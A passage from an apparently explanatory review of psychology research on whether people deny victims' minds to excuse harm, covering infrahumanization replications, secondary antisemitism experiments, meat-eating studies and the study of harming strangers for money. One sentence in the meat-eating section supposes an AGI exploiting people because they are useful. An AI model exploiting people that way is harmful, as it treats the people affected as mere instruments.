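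The third study was again about Lagos, but its method was closer to Castano and Giner-Sorolla's. Participants first rated 64 emotions for how uniquely human and how pleasant they are. They then spent a minute listing uses for a brick, to take their minds off the emotions. Finally, they read about Lagos and rated how typical each emotion was of its residents.

The slopes were negative in all three groups. When UK residents were to blame, the slope was −0.128, so an emotion that people considered 50 points more uniquely human got a rating about 6 points lower. The slope was −0.202 when oil companies were to blame and −0.150 when participants read nothing about harm. The theory predicts the steepest slope for people who feel responsible, but the slope was shallowest when UK residents were to blame, although the differences were far from significant (p = .68 for the two groups who read about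 harm). The researchers applied a test designed for correlations to these slopes, which is unorthodox, but using the correlations gave the same result.

The pleasantness of an emotion made far more difference than its uniqueness to humans. Pleasantness accounted for 47 to 83 percent of the variation in ratings across emotions, depending on the group, compared with at most 12 percent for uniqueness. When participants had read nothing about harm, they rated pleasant emotions as more typical of Lagos residents than unpleasant ones (slope 0.329). When they had read about harm, the relationship reversed, with slopes of −0.198 if UK residents were to blame and −0.314 if oil companies were.

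Brennan and colleagues considered this study more sensitive than their first two because it covered many more emotions. But it was less sensitive in one respect, because the analysis treats each emotion as a single observation. With only about sixty observations per group, two correlations have to differ by roughly 0.3 for the difference to be significant. The study could therefore have missed a moderate change in slope, though the results show no sign of one in the predicted direction.

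### Whether this was a fair test

Defenders of the original finding can point out that none of these studies exactly repeated an earlier one. Buying cheap clothes is very different from genocide. Each shopper contributes very little to the harm and nobody intends it. It is also still going on, so people who feel bad about it can do something other than change their view of the victims. A person who learns that their ancestors wiped out whole communities can't undo the killing. If people dehumanize victims mainly when they can't make amends, as equity theory suggests, the Lagos study may have been a poor test of the original finding.

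The groups may also have differed too little in how responsible they felt. The readings changed this by 19 points in the first study, 13 in the second and 11 in the third. In the clothing study, even participants who had read nothing about harm rated UK residents' responsibility at 61.6, not far below the 69.1 of those who had read that British shoppers were to blame. Perhaps most participants already felt somewhat guilty about their clothes. The researchers checked how responsible people felt but not how guilty, so some participants may have accepted responsibility without being much troubled by it.

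The experiment with aliens makes these reasonable objections less convincing. If people infrahumanize an imaginary species because imaginary humans killed it, the effect can't require much personal guilt or a real historical crime. It would be odd if participants needed more excuses for a made-up massacre than for emissions they really contribute to. The scale of the killing could still be what matters, but no one has tested that directly.

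Researchers can no longer repeat the original experiments exactly. Castano and Giner-Sorolla told the York researchers that they no longer have the list of 59 emotions. Psychologists in 2006 rarely archived their materials, so this needn't suggest anything improper, but it means that no one can check the most influential experiments on the question item by item. The list of sixteen emotions from the Bosnian and Chilean experiments survives. Giving it to a few hundred Serbian adults, with a comparison group who read about the same killings but not about who was responsible, would be a better test than any study so far.

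Until then, how much the failed studies should count depends partly on how strong the original evidence was. Brennan and colleagues report the significance of the crucial interaction for four of the five earlier experiments, and it was clearly significant in only one. Because the original evidence was so weak, three large preregistered studies that found nothing are enough to make the effect doubtful, even if they looked at different victims.

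### Uniquely human emotions that are also nicer

Even if every experiment had worked, the results might show derogation rather than dehumanization. The experiments by Enock and colleagues described earlier suggest that people attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to groups they dislike because most of those on researchers' lists are flattering. A Serbian student who is reminded of the genocide and reacts by disliking Bosnian Muslims would then attribute less tenderness, hope and remorse to them without forming any view about whether they are fully human.

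In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) checked how common the problem is. They collected the emotion words from 152 studies in 84 papers and recruited 600 people to rate 250 emotions. A third of the raters judged how uniquely human each emotion is, a third how pleasant it is to feel, and a third how kind a person who regularly feels it is likely to be. The kindness and pleasantness ratings can differ. For example, raters thought that people who often feel remorse or concern are fairly kind, even though both emotions are unpleasant.

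In 79.6 percent of the 152 studies, the uniquely human emotions were kinder than the others among the pleasant emotions, the unpleasant emotions, or both. Among the ten most cited papers, this was true of 21 of 22 studies, including both experiments by Cehajic and colleagues. Only six of the 152 studies had no such imbalance in either direction.

Across all 250 emotions, the more uniquely human ones were very slightly less kind, with a correlation of −0.13. Most people consider spite, wickedness and schadenfreude largely unique to humans, for example. Uniquely human emotions had seemed kinder because researchers kept choosing words like compassion and hope.

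Bunce and colleagues then showed that the choice of words can produce the result. They asked 140 right-wing British Christians to rate how strongly Christians and Muslims feel various emotions, using the most unbalanced word list from the earlier studies and the best balanced one. With the unbalanced list, participants gave Christians 70.2 and Muslims 60.6 for uniquely human emotions but rated the groups nearly equally for shared ones, which is the pattern known as infrahumanization. With the balanced list, they rated Christians between 4 and 5 points higher for both kinds of emotion, so they still favoured their own group but no longer appeared to deny Muslims' humanity.

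Vaes, who helped develop infrahumanization theory, has replied that far more studies have separated dehumanization from ordinary prejudice than these critics admit. The critics also come from one research group, and several of them worked on both the failed replications and the review of word lists, so their case would be stronger if other laboratories got the same results. But the balanced list came from a study by other researchers, and anyone can look up the ratings of the 250 words.

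It is unclear how much the problem affects Castano and Giner-Sorolla's work, because the review covered only studies that sort emotions into two categories, and they placed emotions on a continuous scale. A longer list might be better balanced, but it is lost, so nobody can check.

The words have another drawback when the people being rated are victims, because remorse, guilt and shame are mostly reactions to having done wrong. A participant who has just read that Serbs murdered Bosnian Muslims might give the victims a low rating for guilt because they have nothing to feel guilty about. On this measure, the low rating would count as a step towards dehumanizing them. This problem didn't seem to arise in the York studies, where participants attributed more of the unpleasant uniquely human emotions to people who had suffered harm. Still, a list that doesn't depend on guilt and remorse would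 be much easier to interpret. None of the experiments on past killing described here relied on a direct question about how much pain the victims could feel.

### Secondary antisemitism

The idea that guilt turns people against their group's victims is older than these experiments. In 1955 the philosopher Theodor Adorno argued from a set of group discussions among Germans that the participants felt latent guilt about the Holocaust and warded it off by projecting it onto Jews. A few years later Peter Schönbach observed a surprising amount of antisemitism among German adolescents. He thought they were reviving Nazi propaganda to justify parents they loved who had been complicit. The Israeli psychoanalyst Zvi Rex is supposed to have said that the Germans will never forgive the Jews for Auschwitz. Scholars use the term "secondary antisemitism" for antisemitism that exists because of the Holocaust.

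Research on secondary antisemitism is mostly about derogation, since it measures hostile opinions and not beliefs about Jews' capacity to feel. But the proposed motive is the same as for dehumanization, and the experiments test it more directly than most.

Surveys can't establish whether guilt about the Holocaust causes prejudice against Jews. Many Germans agree, for example, that Jews exploit the memory of the Holocaust, but someone who simply dislikes Jews will agree with that too. In one German survey, agreement with such statements correlated at up to 0.84 with traditional antisemitism. To test whether guilt is the cause, researchers have to make people think about the Holocaust and see whether their prejudice increases.

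Imhoff and Banse (2009), in *Ongoing Victim Suffering Increases Prejudice*, were the first to do this. German psychology students filled in a questionnaire with 29 statements about Jews, and three months later 63 of them came to the laboratory and read a text about Auschwitz. For some students but not others, the text ended with a statement that Jews still suffer from the consequences today. Half the students were also connected to electrodes that supposedly detected lies but in fact did not. This technique, called a bogus pipeline, is meant to make people admit to opinions they would normally hide.

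Students who read about continuing suffering expressed more prejudice than before if they were connected to the machine, and less if they weren't. Prejudice hardly changed among students whose text didn't mention continuing suffering. It looked as though the reminder had made students more hostile, and those who weren't connected had hidden it out of politeness.

The result came from 48 people, about twelve in each of the four groups. The researchers had excluded another fifteen who misremembered whether the text mentioned lasting consequences, and thirteen of them had read the version that did. So the students who remained in the continuing-suffering groups were the ones who had paid attention to the suffering, or had been willing to, while the other groups lost only two people. The groups may no longer have been comparable.

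Roland Imhoff then won a grant to find out why the effect occurs, but he could not replicate it. *In Search of Experimental Evidence for Secondary Antisemitism* (Imhoff and Messer, 2019) describes eight failed studies that would otherwise have gone unpublished.

The first, with 83 participants, used the same text and a similar fake lie detector. Prejudice did not rise in any condition. The researchers also measured guilt indirectly, by asking participants to judge how well made-up words express various feelings. Reading about continuing suffering did not significantly change this implicit guilt, and people with more of it were no more antisemitic, even when they thought the machine could catch them lying.

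In the second study, some of the 96 students read about the Holocaust and others about the massacre of Chinese people in Nanking by Japanese troops. If guilt is the motive, German students should turn only against the victims of Germans, but if people derogate victims to preserve their belief in a just world, as Lerner argued, they should turn against both. The fake lie detector made no difference for either group of victims, so neither account got any support. Compared with the first questionnaire, prejudice against Jews fell and prejudice against Chinese people rose, the opposite of what would be expected if guilt were the motive.

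Imhoff and Messer suspected that students no longer believe in lie detectors, so they tried less obvious measures. In three studies, participants read about a young man called David S. and later saw hundreds of pairs of blurred faces, choosing the face in each pair that looked more like him. The researchers averaged the choices to produce a picture of the face participants remembered, and other people then rated how warm it looked. If secondary antisemitism affected memory, participants whose text had mentioned the Holocaust should remember a Jewish man as looking colder. In the first study they did, but they also remembered a Christian man as colder in the same circumstances. The second study found no reliable difference, and in the third the Jewish man looked warmer.

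The researchers also wondered whether their students were too left-wing to show an effect, so in the summer of 2014, during the war in Gaza, they surveyed passers-by at Cologne's main railway station, 100 in one study and 196 in another. Half first read a reminder of the Holocaust. Both studies measured criticism of Israel, which might be a more acceptable outlet for resentment than open antisemitism. The reminder had practically no effect on it, with averages of 3.02 and 3.06 in the first study and 3.78 and 3.76 in the second. In the last study, 98 students watched news footage of rocket attacks on an Israeli village. A reminder of the Holocaust did not reliably change their empathy for the victims or the amount they offered to donate.

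The average effect across the eight studies was almost exactly zero. None of the studies was large, and none exactly repeated the first experiment. Imhoff and Messer write that they kept changing the method to "hunt down an effect" when they should have run one very large study. They concede that the 2009 result may have been a fluke. They also suggest that times may have changed, because the original data came from 2007, when the German government was publicly negotiating Jewish compensation claims, which many Germans resented. That explanation may be right, but if guilt drives the reaction, it should appear without a dispute over money. The report is more credible because Imhoff had good reason to want his own finding to hold up.

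In an experiment in Hungary, however, participants who read a flattering account of their country's part in the Holocaust, which stressed heroism and forced collaboration, agreed more with antisemitic statements about the Holocaust than those who read about willing collaboration. An explanation based on guilt would predict the opposite, because the second group had more to feel guilty about.

The newest evidence suggests that prejudice may come first and the excuses later. In *Revisiting Secondary Antisemitism* (2026), Babińska, Rees and Bilewicz surveyed 662 Poles and 672 Germans in 2019 and again in 2022. They measured antisemitism and how far people flattered their own nation's record, asking what percentage of Poles or Germans had felt compassion for Jews, helped them, enjoyed their suffering or collaborated with the Nazis. People in both countries gave flattering estimates. Poles estimated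 on average that 51 percent of their compatriots had helped Jews, though historians put the share of active rescuers below 2.5 percent, and Germans estimated that 25 percent of Germans had helped.

People who were more antisemitic in 2019 held a more flattering view of their nation's record in 2022 than their earlier answers would predict. The standardized effect was 0.13 in Poland and 0.15 in Germany. The reverse effect, of a flattering view in 2019 on antisemitism in 2022, was practically zero in Germany and 0.07 in Poland, where it did not hold up in a stricter analysis.

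These effects are small, and the Polish figures in the two directions are close enough that the contrast could be partly chance. Something the survey didn't measure, such as nationalism, might also increase both distorted memory and prejudice. Babińska and colleagues also tested a slightly different claim from Adorno's. They asked whether a distorted memory of the Holocaust leads to prejudice, but someone who believes that half of all Poles rescued Jews has already escaped the guilt and has less need to think badly of the victims. Adorno's theory applies most to people who know what their country did and are ashamed of it, and the survey didn't ask about shame.

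## Meat eaters and the minds of farm animals

Most people eat meat, but most also dislike the thought of animals suffering, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. *Resolving the meat-paradox* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2017) reports that about 97 percent of Americans eat meat and that the American meat industry processed nine billion land animals in 2010. Someone who feels uneasy about eating meat can become a vegetarian, avoid thinking about where meat comes from, or find an excuse for eating it. When researchers asked around 300 people why it is all right to eat meat, about a fifth of the reasons were that it is natural, and about a tenth were that it is normal. Another excuse is that cows and sheep don't feel or understand very much, which is a form of mind denial.

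Studies of meat eating avoid two problems with the experiments on past killing. Meat eaters contribute to the harm themselves, and the researchers asked directly about capacities such as pain and fear instead of relying on a list of flattering emotions. The harm is also instrumental, because people kill cows for food and not because they think the cows deserve it. In this way it resembles hurting a stranger for money, or an AGI exploiting people because they are useful.

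A person can reasonably doubt that a cow, unlike a human victim, plans or imagines much. A low rating of a cow's mind is therefore not evidence that the rater is excusing harm. The evidence has to come from ratings that change when only the cow's place in someone's diet has changed.

### Beef jerky and cashews

In the simplest experiment, from Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian's *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), participants ate either beef jerky or cashew nuts, then answered questions about animals in general and a cow in particular. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals and gave the cow a lower moral status.

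Eating beef affected the cow's perceived mind only indirectly. It presumably lowered people's moral concern, and people with less moral concern also attributed to the cow fewer of the mental states needed for suffering. The link between moral concern and perceived mind is a correlation, so perceived mind could instead influence moral concern, or both could reflect a general attitude to animals.

This is the only meat experiment described here in which people ate first and gave their opinions afterwards, so it fits the definition of after-the-fact rationalization better than the more famous experiments that followed. How much the cow mattered to people clearly changed, but they can care less about a cow without thinking that it feels less.

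### A cow bound for slaughter

In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. In the captions, they told students that the first animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing, and that the second would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat. Students rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, including pain, fear, joy and planning, on a scale from 1 (definitely does not possess) to 7 (definitely does possess).

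Students rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on average and those of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.08. Knowing that an animal will be slaughtered gives no information about what it can feel, so the drop needs some other explanation. The averages cover all 15 capacities, including seeing and hearing, so it isn't clear whether students thought the animal bound for slaughter was less able to feel or only less able to think.

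Students always rated the animal bound for slaughter after the other one. They had filled in the same form a few minutes earlier, so they might have given lower numbers the second time out of boredom, or because they assumed the researchers wanted a different answer.

A comparison with 57 vegetarian students partly deals with this. Their ratings were 5.06 for the grazing animal and 5.07 for the other. If repetition alone lowered ratings, the vegetarians' ratings should have fallen too. The comparison also counts against a version of Lerner's theory in which anyone who hears that an animal will be killed takes comfort in thinking it feels little. However, the vegetarians were about four years older on average and filled in the form near a vegetarian restaurant rather than in a laboratory. People who have thought hard about animals may also give steadier answers. Bastian and colleagues warned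 that the two groups were hard to compare directly.

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. On average, the 959 American meat eaters in the analysis rated the grazing animal's mind at 4.81 and the other's at 4.66. The effect size d, here the average difference divided by how much that difference varies between people, was 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original. With so many participants, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

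But the replication has the same design problem as the original. People still rated the animal bound for slaughter second, and the researchers dropped the five-minute task between the two ratings. They found that it didn't matter which species came first, or which of two studies in the survey came first, but these checks don't show what would happen if people rated the animal bound for slaughter first. Like the original, the replication had no vegetarian group.

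Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, did vary the order. In their first study, some participants saw the harmed animal first and others saw it second. The order made no difference, and ratings were again lower for the harmed animal. But the researchers had also changed the pictures to show the harmed animal being slaughtered instead of standing in a field, which may simply have made it look less alert.

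Their second study suggests that the picture mattered. All participants first rated a cow or pig shown in a field. Some then saw a picture of slaughter, while others saw the field picture again with text explaining that the animal was about to be killed for meat. Ratings fell reliably only among those who saw the slaughter picture.

These are the average ratings from all three papers, which used similar lists of capacities and the same seven-point scale:

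| Experiment | Participants | Animal in a field | Animal killed for meat | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, text only | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, text only | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study, picture of slaughter | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, picture of slaughter | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 |
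| Tan and colleagues, second study, text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

The study in the last row is closest to the original method, and it is the one that shows no effect. This is possibly because its questions were about cows or pigs in general instead of the animal in the picture, and people may be slower to revise their view of a whole species. The difference between the text and picture groups was also not significant, so the text may have had an effect too small for the study to detect.

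The drop is real but small, and none of these experiments found it while both varying the order and keeping the pictures the same. "Denial" is also a strong word for a change of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, which could occur without anyone concluding that cows are mindless.

### Waiting for the roast beef

The third study by Bastian and colleagues is better designed. Students first rated a cow or a sheep in a field. After the students had spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the researchers invited them to take part in a study of consumer behavior in which they might have to eat meat. Anyone who didn't want to could cross out the letter e in a passage of text instead. Eight people declined, leaving 120.

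The students learned only then what they would be eating. Some would get roast beef or lamb, and the others would get apples. All of them wrote an essay about how cattle or sheep become packaged meat, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples on the table in front of them. Before leaving to fetch plates and cutlery, the experimenters asked the students to fill in another rating form, this time for the animal they had just written about.

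The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students expecting to eat meat, and from 4.40 to 4.38 among those expecting apples. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = .009).

Comparison with the apple group rules out several other explanations for the drop, leaving the expectation of eating the animal. The apple group also filled in the form twice, so repetition can't explain the drop. They had thought about meat production, could see the same roast and had agreed that they might eat meat, so none of these is enough to lower ratings. The eight people who declined left before finding out which food they would get, so their departure can't have made the two groups different, a common problem in experiments on dissonance.

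The apple group's results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which reading a sentence about the abattoir was enough to lower ratings. If a reminder of slaughter causes dissonance in meat eaters, writing an essay about meat production should have affected the apple group too. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay writers could avoid words like "butchered", and that being given apples spared them the dissonance for the moment. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

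Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study. Tan and colleagues worked online, so they could only ask people to choose a meat dish to cook in the coming week. The best evidence that people deny animals' minds because of their own part in the harm therefore comes from one experiment with 120 students. At the second rating, the difference between the meat and apple groups was only just significant (p = .033).

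### Seeing an animal as food

People might also lower their ratings of an animal's mind without feeling any guilt. Someone who thinks of an animal as food may focus on whether it is tender or tasty and overlook its capacity to suffer, because that is irrelevant to cooking.

Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tested this with an animal their participants had never eaten. Eighty Americans read about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. One group read only about the animal, and another read that storms often knock it out of trees and kill it. A third read that local people collect and cook the ones that die in storms, and a fourth that local people hunt it for food. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much the animal would suffer if someone harmed it.

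Participants who read about people eating the kangaroo thought it would suffer less. Whether the animal had simply died or humans had killed it made no detectable difference, but with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of human responsibility. The participants had no part in any of this and so had nothing to excuse, which shows that people can come to see an animal as less able to suffer without having a bad conscience.

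This could explain the results with the abattoir captions, which also presented the animal as food. It explains the roast beef experiment less well, because the apple group had just written an essay about turning animals into food and their ratings hardly changed. Still, people who are about to eat lamb with rosemary and garlic may well think of sheep as food more vividly than people waiting for an apple. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some participants that another person will eat the meat in front of them. Bratanova and colleagues think both processes usually operate together.

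### Whether it makes people feel better

If mind denial is an excuse, it should relieve some discomfort. In the roast beef experiment, students reported their mood after the second rating, on a scale where higher scores meant more negative feelings. Expecting to eat meat had no reliable direct effect on mood, with the meat group averaging 2.03 and the apple group 1.84 (p = .321).

Bastian and colleagues argue that their theory predicts this, because students had already had the chance to feel better by lowering their ratings. They point out that students whose ratings had fallen more felt less negative. The correlation was −.19, so changes in the ratings account for less than 4 percent of the differences in mood. They also estimated an indirect effect of expecting meat on mood, through the change in ratings, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero.

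This is weak support, because we would expect the two groups to have similar moods whether the denial worked or nobody had been upset in the first place. A student who cares little about cows could also lower the rating readily and feel fine about lunch without one causing the other.

The second study by Tan and colleagues measured mood before and after the reminder of slaughter. People whose ratings fell more had a smaller increase in negative feelings, with a correlation about the same size as before (.20). In Tan and colleagues' first study, the corresponding correlation was .14 and not significant. The pattern is fairly consistent but only correlational.

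There is better evidence that reminders can upset people. *Neutralising the meat paradox* (2018) reports an experiment with 460 participants, in which those who learned about the life of an Australian meat lamb had more negative feelings than those who read about the nutritional benefits of meat. Those feelings might be guilt, but they might also be pity, which a vegetarian would feel too.

### Which people and which animals

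If dissonance causes mind denial, it should be most common among people who love meat and also care about animals, because they should feel the most conflict, while people who don't care about animals have nothing to resolve. Tan and colleagues tested this by measuring more than 30 traits and attitudes in their first study and a similar number in their second.

The results for caring about animals do not fit the theory. In the first study, people who identified strongly with animals or felt more empathy for them attributed more mind to animals in general, but a reminder of slaughter did not lower their ratings any more than other people's. The same was true of agreeableness and compassion in both studies. Perhaps people who care most deal with the conflict in other ways, such as eating less meat.

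Commitment to eating meat fits the theory better, but only in the second study, where committed meat eaters lowered their ratings after a reminder and less committed ones did not. Commitment made no difference in the first study. The personality findings also differed between the studies. The first study suggested that emotionally volatile people and those who scored low on intellect, a trait linked to enjoying ideas, denied animals' minds more. The researchers predicted the same for the second study, but instead found more denial among people who were less open to experience or worse at regulating their emotions. With this many comparisons and no correction for their number, a few will be significant by chance. The most consistent result was for the broad group of traits that includes openness and intellect, though intellect mattered in the first study and openness in the second.

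Researchers have also compared species. In the first study by Bastian and colleagues, students rated 32 species, from gorillas to houseflies, and the more willing they were to eat a species, the less mind they thought it had (r = −.42). Jacobs and colleagues found almost the same correlation (−.45). But people may choose to eat animals that they already think have simple minds, which would not be rationalization. The choice of species also matters, since an earlier study of mostly mammals and birds found no such relationship.

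Jacobs and colleagues also compared people instead of species, and the relationship nearly disappeared. People who attributed more mind to animals overall were barely less willing to eat them (r = −.06), so seeing more mind in animals doesn't seem to put many people off meat.

*The Meat Paradox and Mind Denial*, a summary by GenV, a group that campaigns for plant-based diets, describes research by the psychologist Ioannidou in which people denied the minds of whichever animals they used. Meat eaters did this for all farmed animals, people who ate fish but no meat did it for fish, and vegetarians did it for dairy cows. This pattern is more specific than general indifference to animals would produce. But someone who thinks fish feel little has a good reason to give up beef and keep eating fish, so the belief may have come before the diet.

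### Before one meal and after another

In the roast beef experiment, students rated the animal before eating any of the beef, so their lower ratings can't have been a reaction to the meal. They had agreed to eat the meat, and the ratings could have been a reaction to that commitment, which in dissonance theory can cause discomfort before anyone acts on it. But the lower ratings seem at least partly anticipatory, a way for students to remove an objection to what they were about to do. Bastian told Scientific American that people deny animals' minds so they can eat meat with less bad feeling.

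Bastian and colleagues base their account on a version of dissonance theory in which people reduce dissonance in order to carry out what they have decided to do. They contrast maintaining a normal, continuing habit with inventing justifications after a socially condemned act. According to Bastian and Loughnan, each time people reduce their dissonance about eating meat, they become more committed to the practice. Habits and social norms then make the dissonance less likely to arise.

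When people eat meat habitually, it is hard to separate what they believe before the harm from what they believe after it. An adult who has eaten meat since childhood has already had thousands of such meals and expects thousands more. The belief that cows feel little excuses the past meals and makes the next ones easier, as in the gradual slide that Bandura described. Random assignment shows only that the prospect of this particular meal lowered the ratings, not how much of the students' starting opinion of cows came from earlier meals.

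*Disentangling the meat paradox* (Buttlar and Pauer, 2026), the newest review, tries to restore the distinction between ambivalence and dissonance. Ambivalence means having mixed feelings about meat and is strongest when people are choosing what to eat, while dissonance arises once they have committed themselves. People who are still choosing are more open to changing their behavior, whereas people who have chosen tend to defend the choice. Buttlar and Pauer also dispute the idea that habits keep the conflict out of everyday life. In a representative German survey, 66.8 percent of meat eaters reported feeling conflicted about meat.

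*The temporal dynamics of attitudinal conflict in daily life* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) followed people through their daily meals instead of creating the conflict in a laboratory. Meat eaters who felt dissonance after eating meat at first denied responsibility for choosing it, and their discomfort eased at the same time. When the conflict returned, they did not repeat this excuse, and Buttlar and Pauer report that the participants' attitudes to meat became more consistent instead. So people's first excuse after a real meal may have nothing to do with the animal's mind.

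Former meat eaters could help separate the two purposes of mind denial, because they have past meals to excuse but few or no future ones to prepare for. If people deny animals' minds mainly to excuse past meals, some of that denial should remain after they give up meat. The 57 vegetarians in the 2012 study, many of whom had presumably once eaten meat, attributed much more mind to the animals than the meat eaters did, and did not lower their ratings when reminded of slaughter. This suggests that denial has more to do with still eating meat than with having eaten it. But people who see more mind in animals are also more likely to become vegetarians, so researchers would need to question the same people before and after they give up meat.

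## Harming or shortchanging strangers for money

People who hurt a stranger for money don't necessarily dislike him, just as meat eaters don't necessarily dislike cows. People can honestly doubt how much a cow feels, but they have no reason to think a random stranger feels less than other people do. So if they rate his mind lower once they stand to gain from hurting him, honest doubt is not a good explanation. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to imagine injuring someone for money, and economists by letting people take real money from each other.

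### Sweatshops, drones, a thumb and a pinprick

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) contrast instrumental violence, which people commit for gain, with moral violence, which they commit because they think the victim deserves it. Someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer needs him to have meant what he did, to suffer, and to understand why he is suffering. Denying him a mind would defeat that purpose, so dehumanization should make it easier to harm people for gain but not to punish them.

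The researchers measured dehumanization by asking, on a scale from 1 to 5, how capable victims are of planning, of feeling pain, of love and compassion, and of anger and hatred. Including both pleasant and unpleasant emotions reduces the problem that Enock and colleagues found in research on infrahumanization.

The first two experiments were surveys. In one, some of the 187 participants said how much they approved of buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals, and others said how much they approved of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. People who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and animals approved more of using them (r = −.39), but how much mind people saw in murderers and soldiers was unrelated to approval of killing them (r = −.01). The other survey asked 101 people about military drone strikes. Those who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes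 that kill civilians as a side effect (r = −.34), but there was no reliable relationship for strikes that kill terrorists (r = .11).

Participants stated their approval before they rated anyone's mind. Those who approved of sweatshop goods might then have played down the workers' feelings to justify their answer, or they might have approved because they already thought little of the workers. The York study of garment workers counts slightly against the first explanation, because learning of shoppers' complicity made no difference.

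In the third experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were told they would get $2 million for it, and others that he recruited poor young women into prostitution. The researchers described him either as a 29-year-old called John who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure", or only as a man. On a seven-point scale, willingness to break his thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the unnamed man and 3.90 for John (p = .025). Willingness to break it as punishment hardly differed, at 4.04 and 4.13 respectively.

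This experiment tests dehumanization that comes before harm, and its evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The claim that the description matters for money but not for punishment depends on the difference between the two effects, which was not statistically significant (p = .086). "A man" is also very mild dehumanizing language. The researchers didn't call him an animal or say that he felt nothing, so people may have been more reluctant to hurt John only because they knew something about him.

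The fourth experiment is the most relevant to rationalization, because it reversed the order. Rai and colleagues asked some of 352 participants to imagine pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or as punishment because he was evil and enjoyed making people suffer. The rest read matching descriptions without imagining any harm. Everyone then rated the stranger's mind:

| Stranger | No harm imagined | Harm imagined |
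|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pricked for $10 | 4.46 | 3.91 |
| Evil, pricked as punishment | 3.78 | 3.98 |

People who imagined hurting an ordinary stranger for money saw less mind in him, by more than half a point on a five-point scale. People who imagined punishing an evil stranger saw slightly more mind in him, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .082).

The drop is large, and the researchers assigned people to conditions at random and asked about minds directly. But nobody harmed anyone in any of the five experiments. The participants were Americans recruited online, who were paid 25 cents to fill in a questionnaire. Imagining a pinprick gives people very little to feel guilty about, so it is odd that it produced a bigger change than the prospect of eating roast beef. Perhaps people who think about a stranger as a way to earn $10 stop thinking about his inner life, much as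 people seem to do with an animal they regard as food. Those who would readily prick him might also infer, as Bem's theory suggests, that he doesn't matter much to them. To show that people were excusing themselves, the researchers would have needed to measure guilt and to include a group who imagined someone else pricking the stranger for $10.

The fifth experiment repeated the fourth with 362 people and a stranger who was asleep. Imagining the pinprick for money did not lower ratings of his mind, which averaged 2.99 with harm and 2.85 without. Rai and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people have no need to dehumanize someone who already seems to lack much of a mind. That may be right, but a rating of 2.85 on a scale that starts at 1 could still have fallen. The main finding, that harming people for money lowers their perceived mind, therefore appeared in one of the two experiments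 that could have shown it.

### Punishment and blatant dehumanization

Other researchers think dehumanization does have something to do with moral violence. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae et al., 2025) combined 120 studies totaling 128,022 participants. Support for violence against a group correlated at .35 with dehumanizing the group and at .16 with disliking it. When the researchers considered both together, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, but dislike no longer did.

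Most of the measures of dislike in those studies were crude, such as asking how cold people felt towards the group. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples and also asked about hatred, disgust, and how immoral and stupid the group seemed. Americans rated Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other, as did Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. In all seven samples, people who dehumanized the other group more were more willing to support extreme violence such as executing prisoners, even after the researchers accounted for dislike.

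In the combined studies, the relationship between dehumanization and violence was strongest when the group was a wartime enemy or had broken moral rules. Rai and colleagues, however, found dehumanization to be unrelated to moral violence, and violence against terrorists and invading soldiers looks like moral violence because many participants would say they deserve to suffer.

But the two teams measured different things. Landry and colleagues studied blatant dehumanization, which means openly denying that a group is fully human. For their main measure, they showed people the well-known picture of human evolution, from a creature on all fours to an upright man, and asked how human they considered the group, from 0 to 100. A person who rates terrorists at 40 may still think they can plan an attack and feel pain. When the researchers asked people who gave ratings of 70 or less what they meant,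 59 percent said they really believed the group was less than human, and 41 percent said they had been expressing some other attitude.

Landry and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from using one word for both blatant dehumanization and mind denial. They suggest that mind denial may encourage instrumental violence while blatant dehumanization encourages moral violence, but they did not test this. Some of their questions mixed the two motives, since people can support bombing enemy cities either as revenge or to win a war. So their results don't support a general rule that dehumanization matters only when people harm others for gain, though the rule could still hold for mind denial.

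They also offer little evidence about rationalization. In their one experiment, 753 Americans either saw news reports and videos of Russian soldiers who regretted the invasion or saw nothing. Those who saw the reports dehumanized the soldiers less and were less supportive of war crimes against them. This suggests that changing how people see a group can change how much violence they accept, but the experiment didn't test whether accepting violence changes how they see the group.

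### The corruption game

Economists have run experiments with small amounts of real money. *Conveniently upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) describes a "corruption game" in which one player can take from another and may want to believe that the other is greedy. The working-paper version (Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia, 2010) describes the first experiment, with 64 students at a private university in Argentina.

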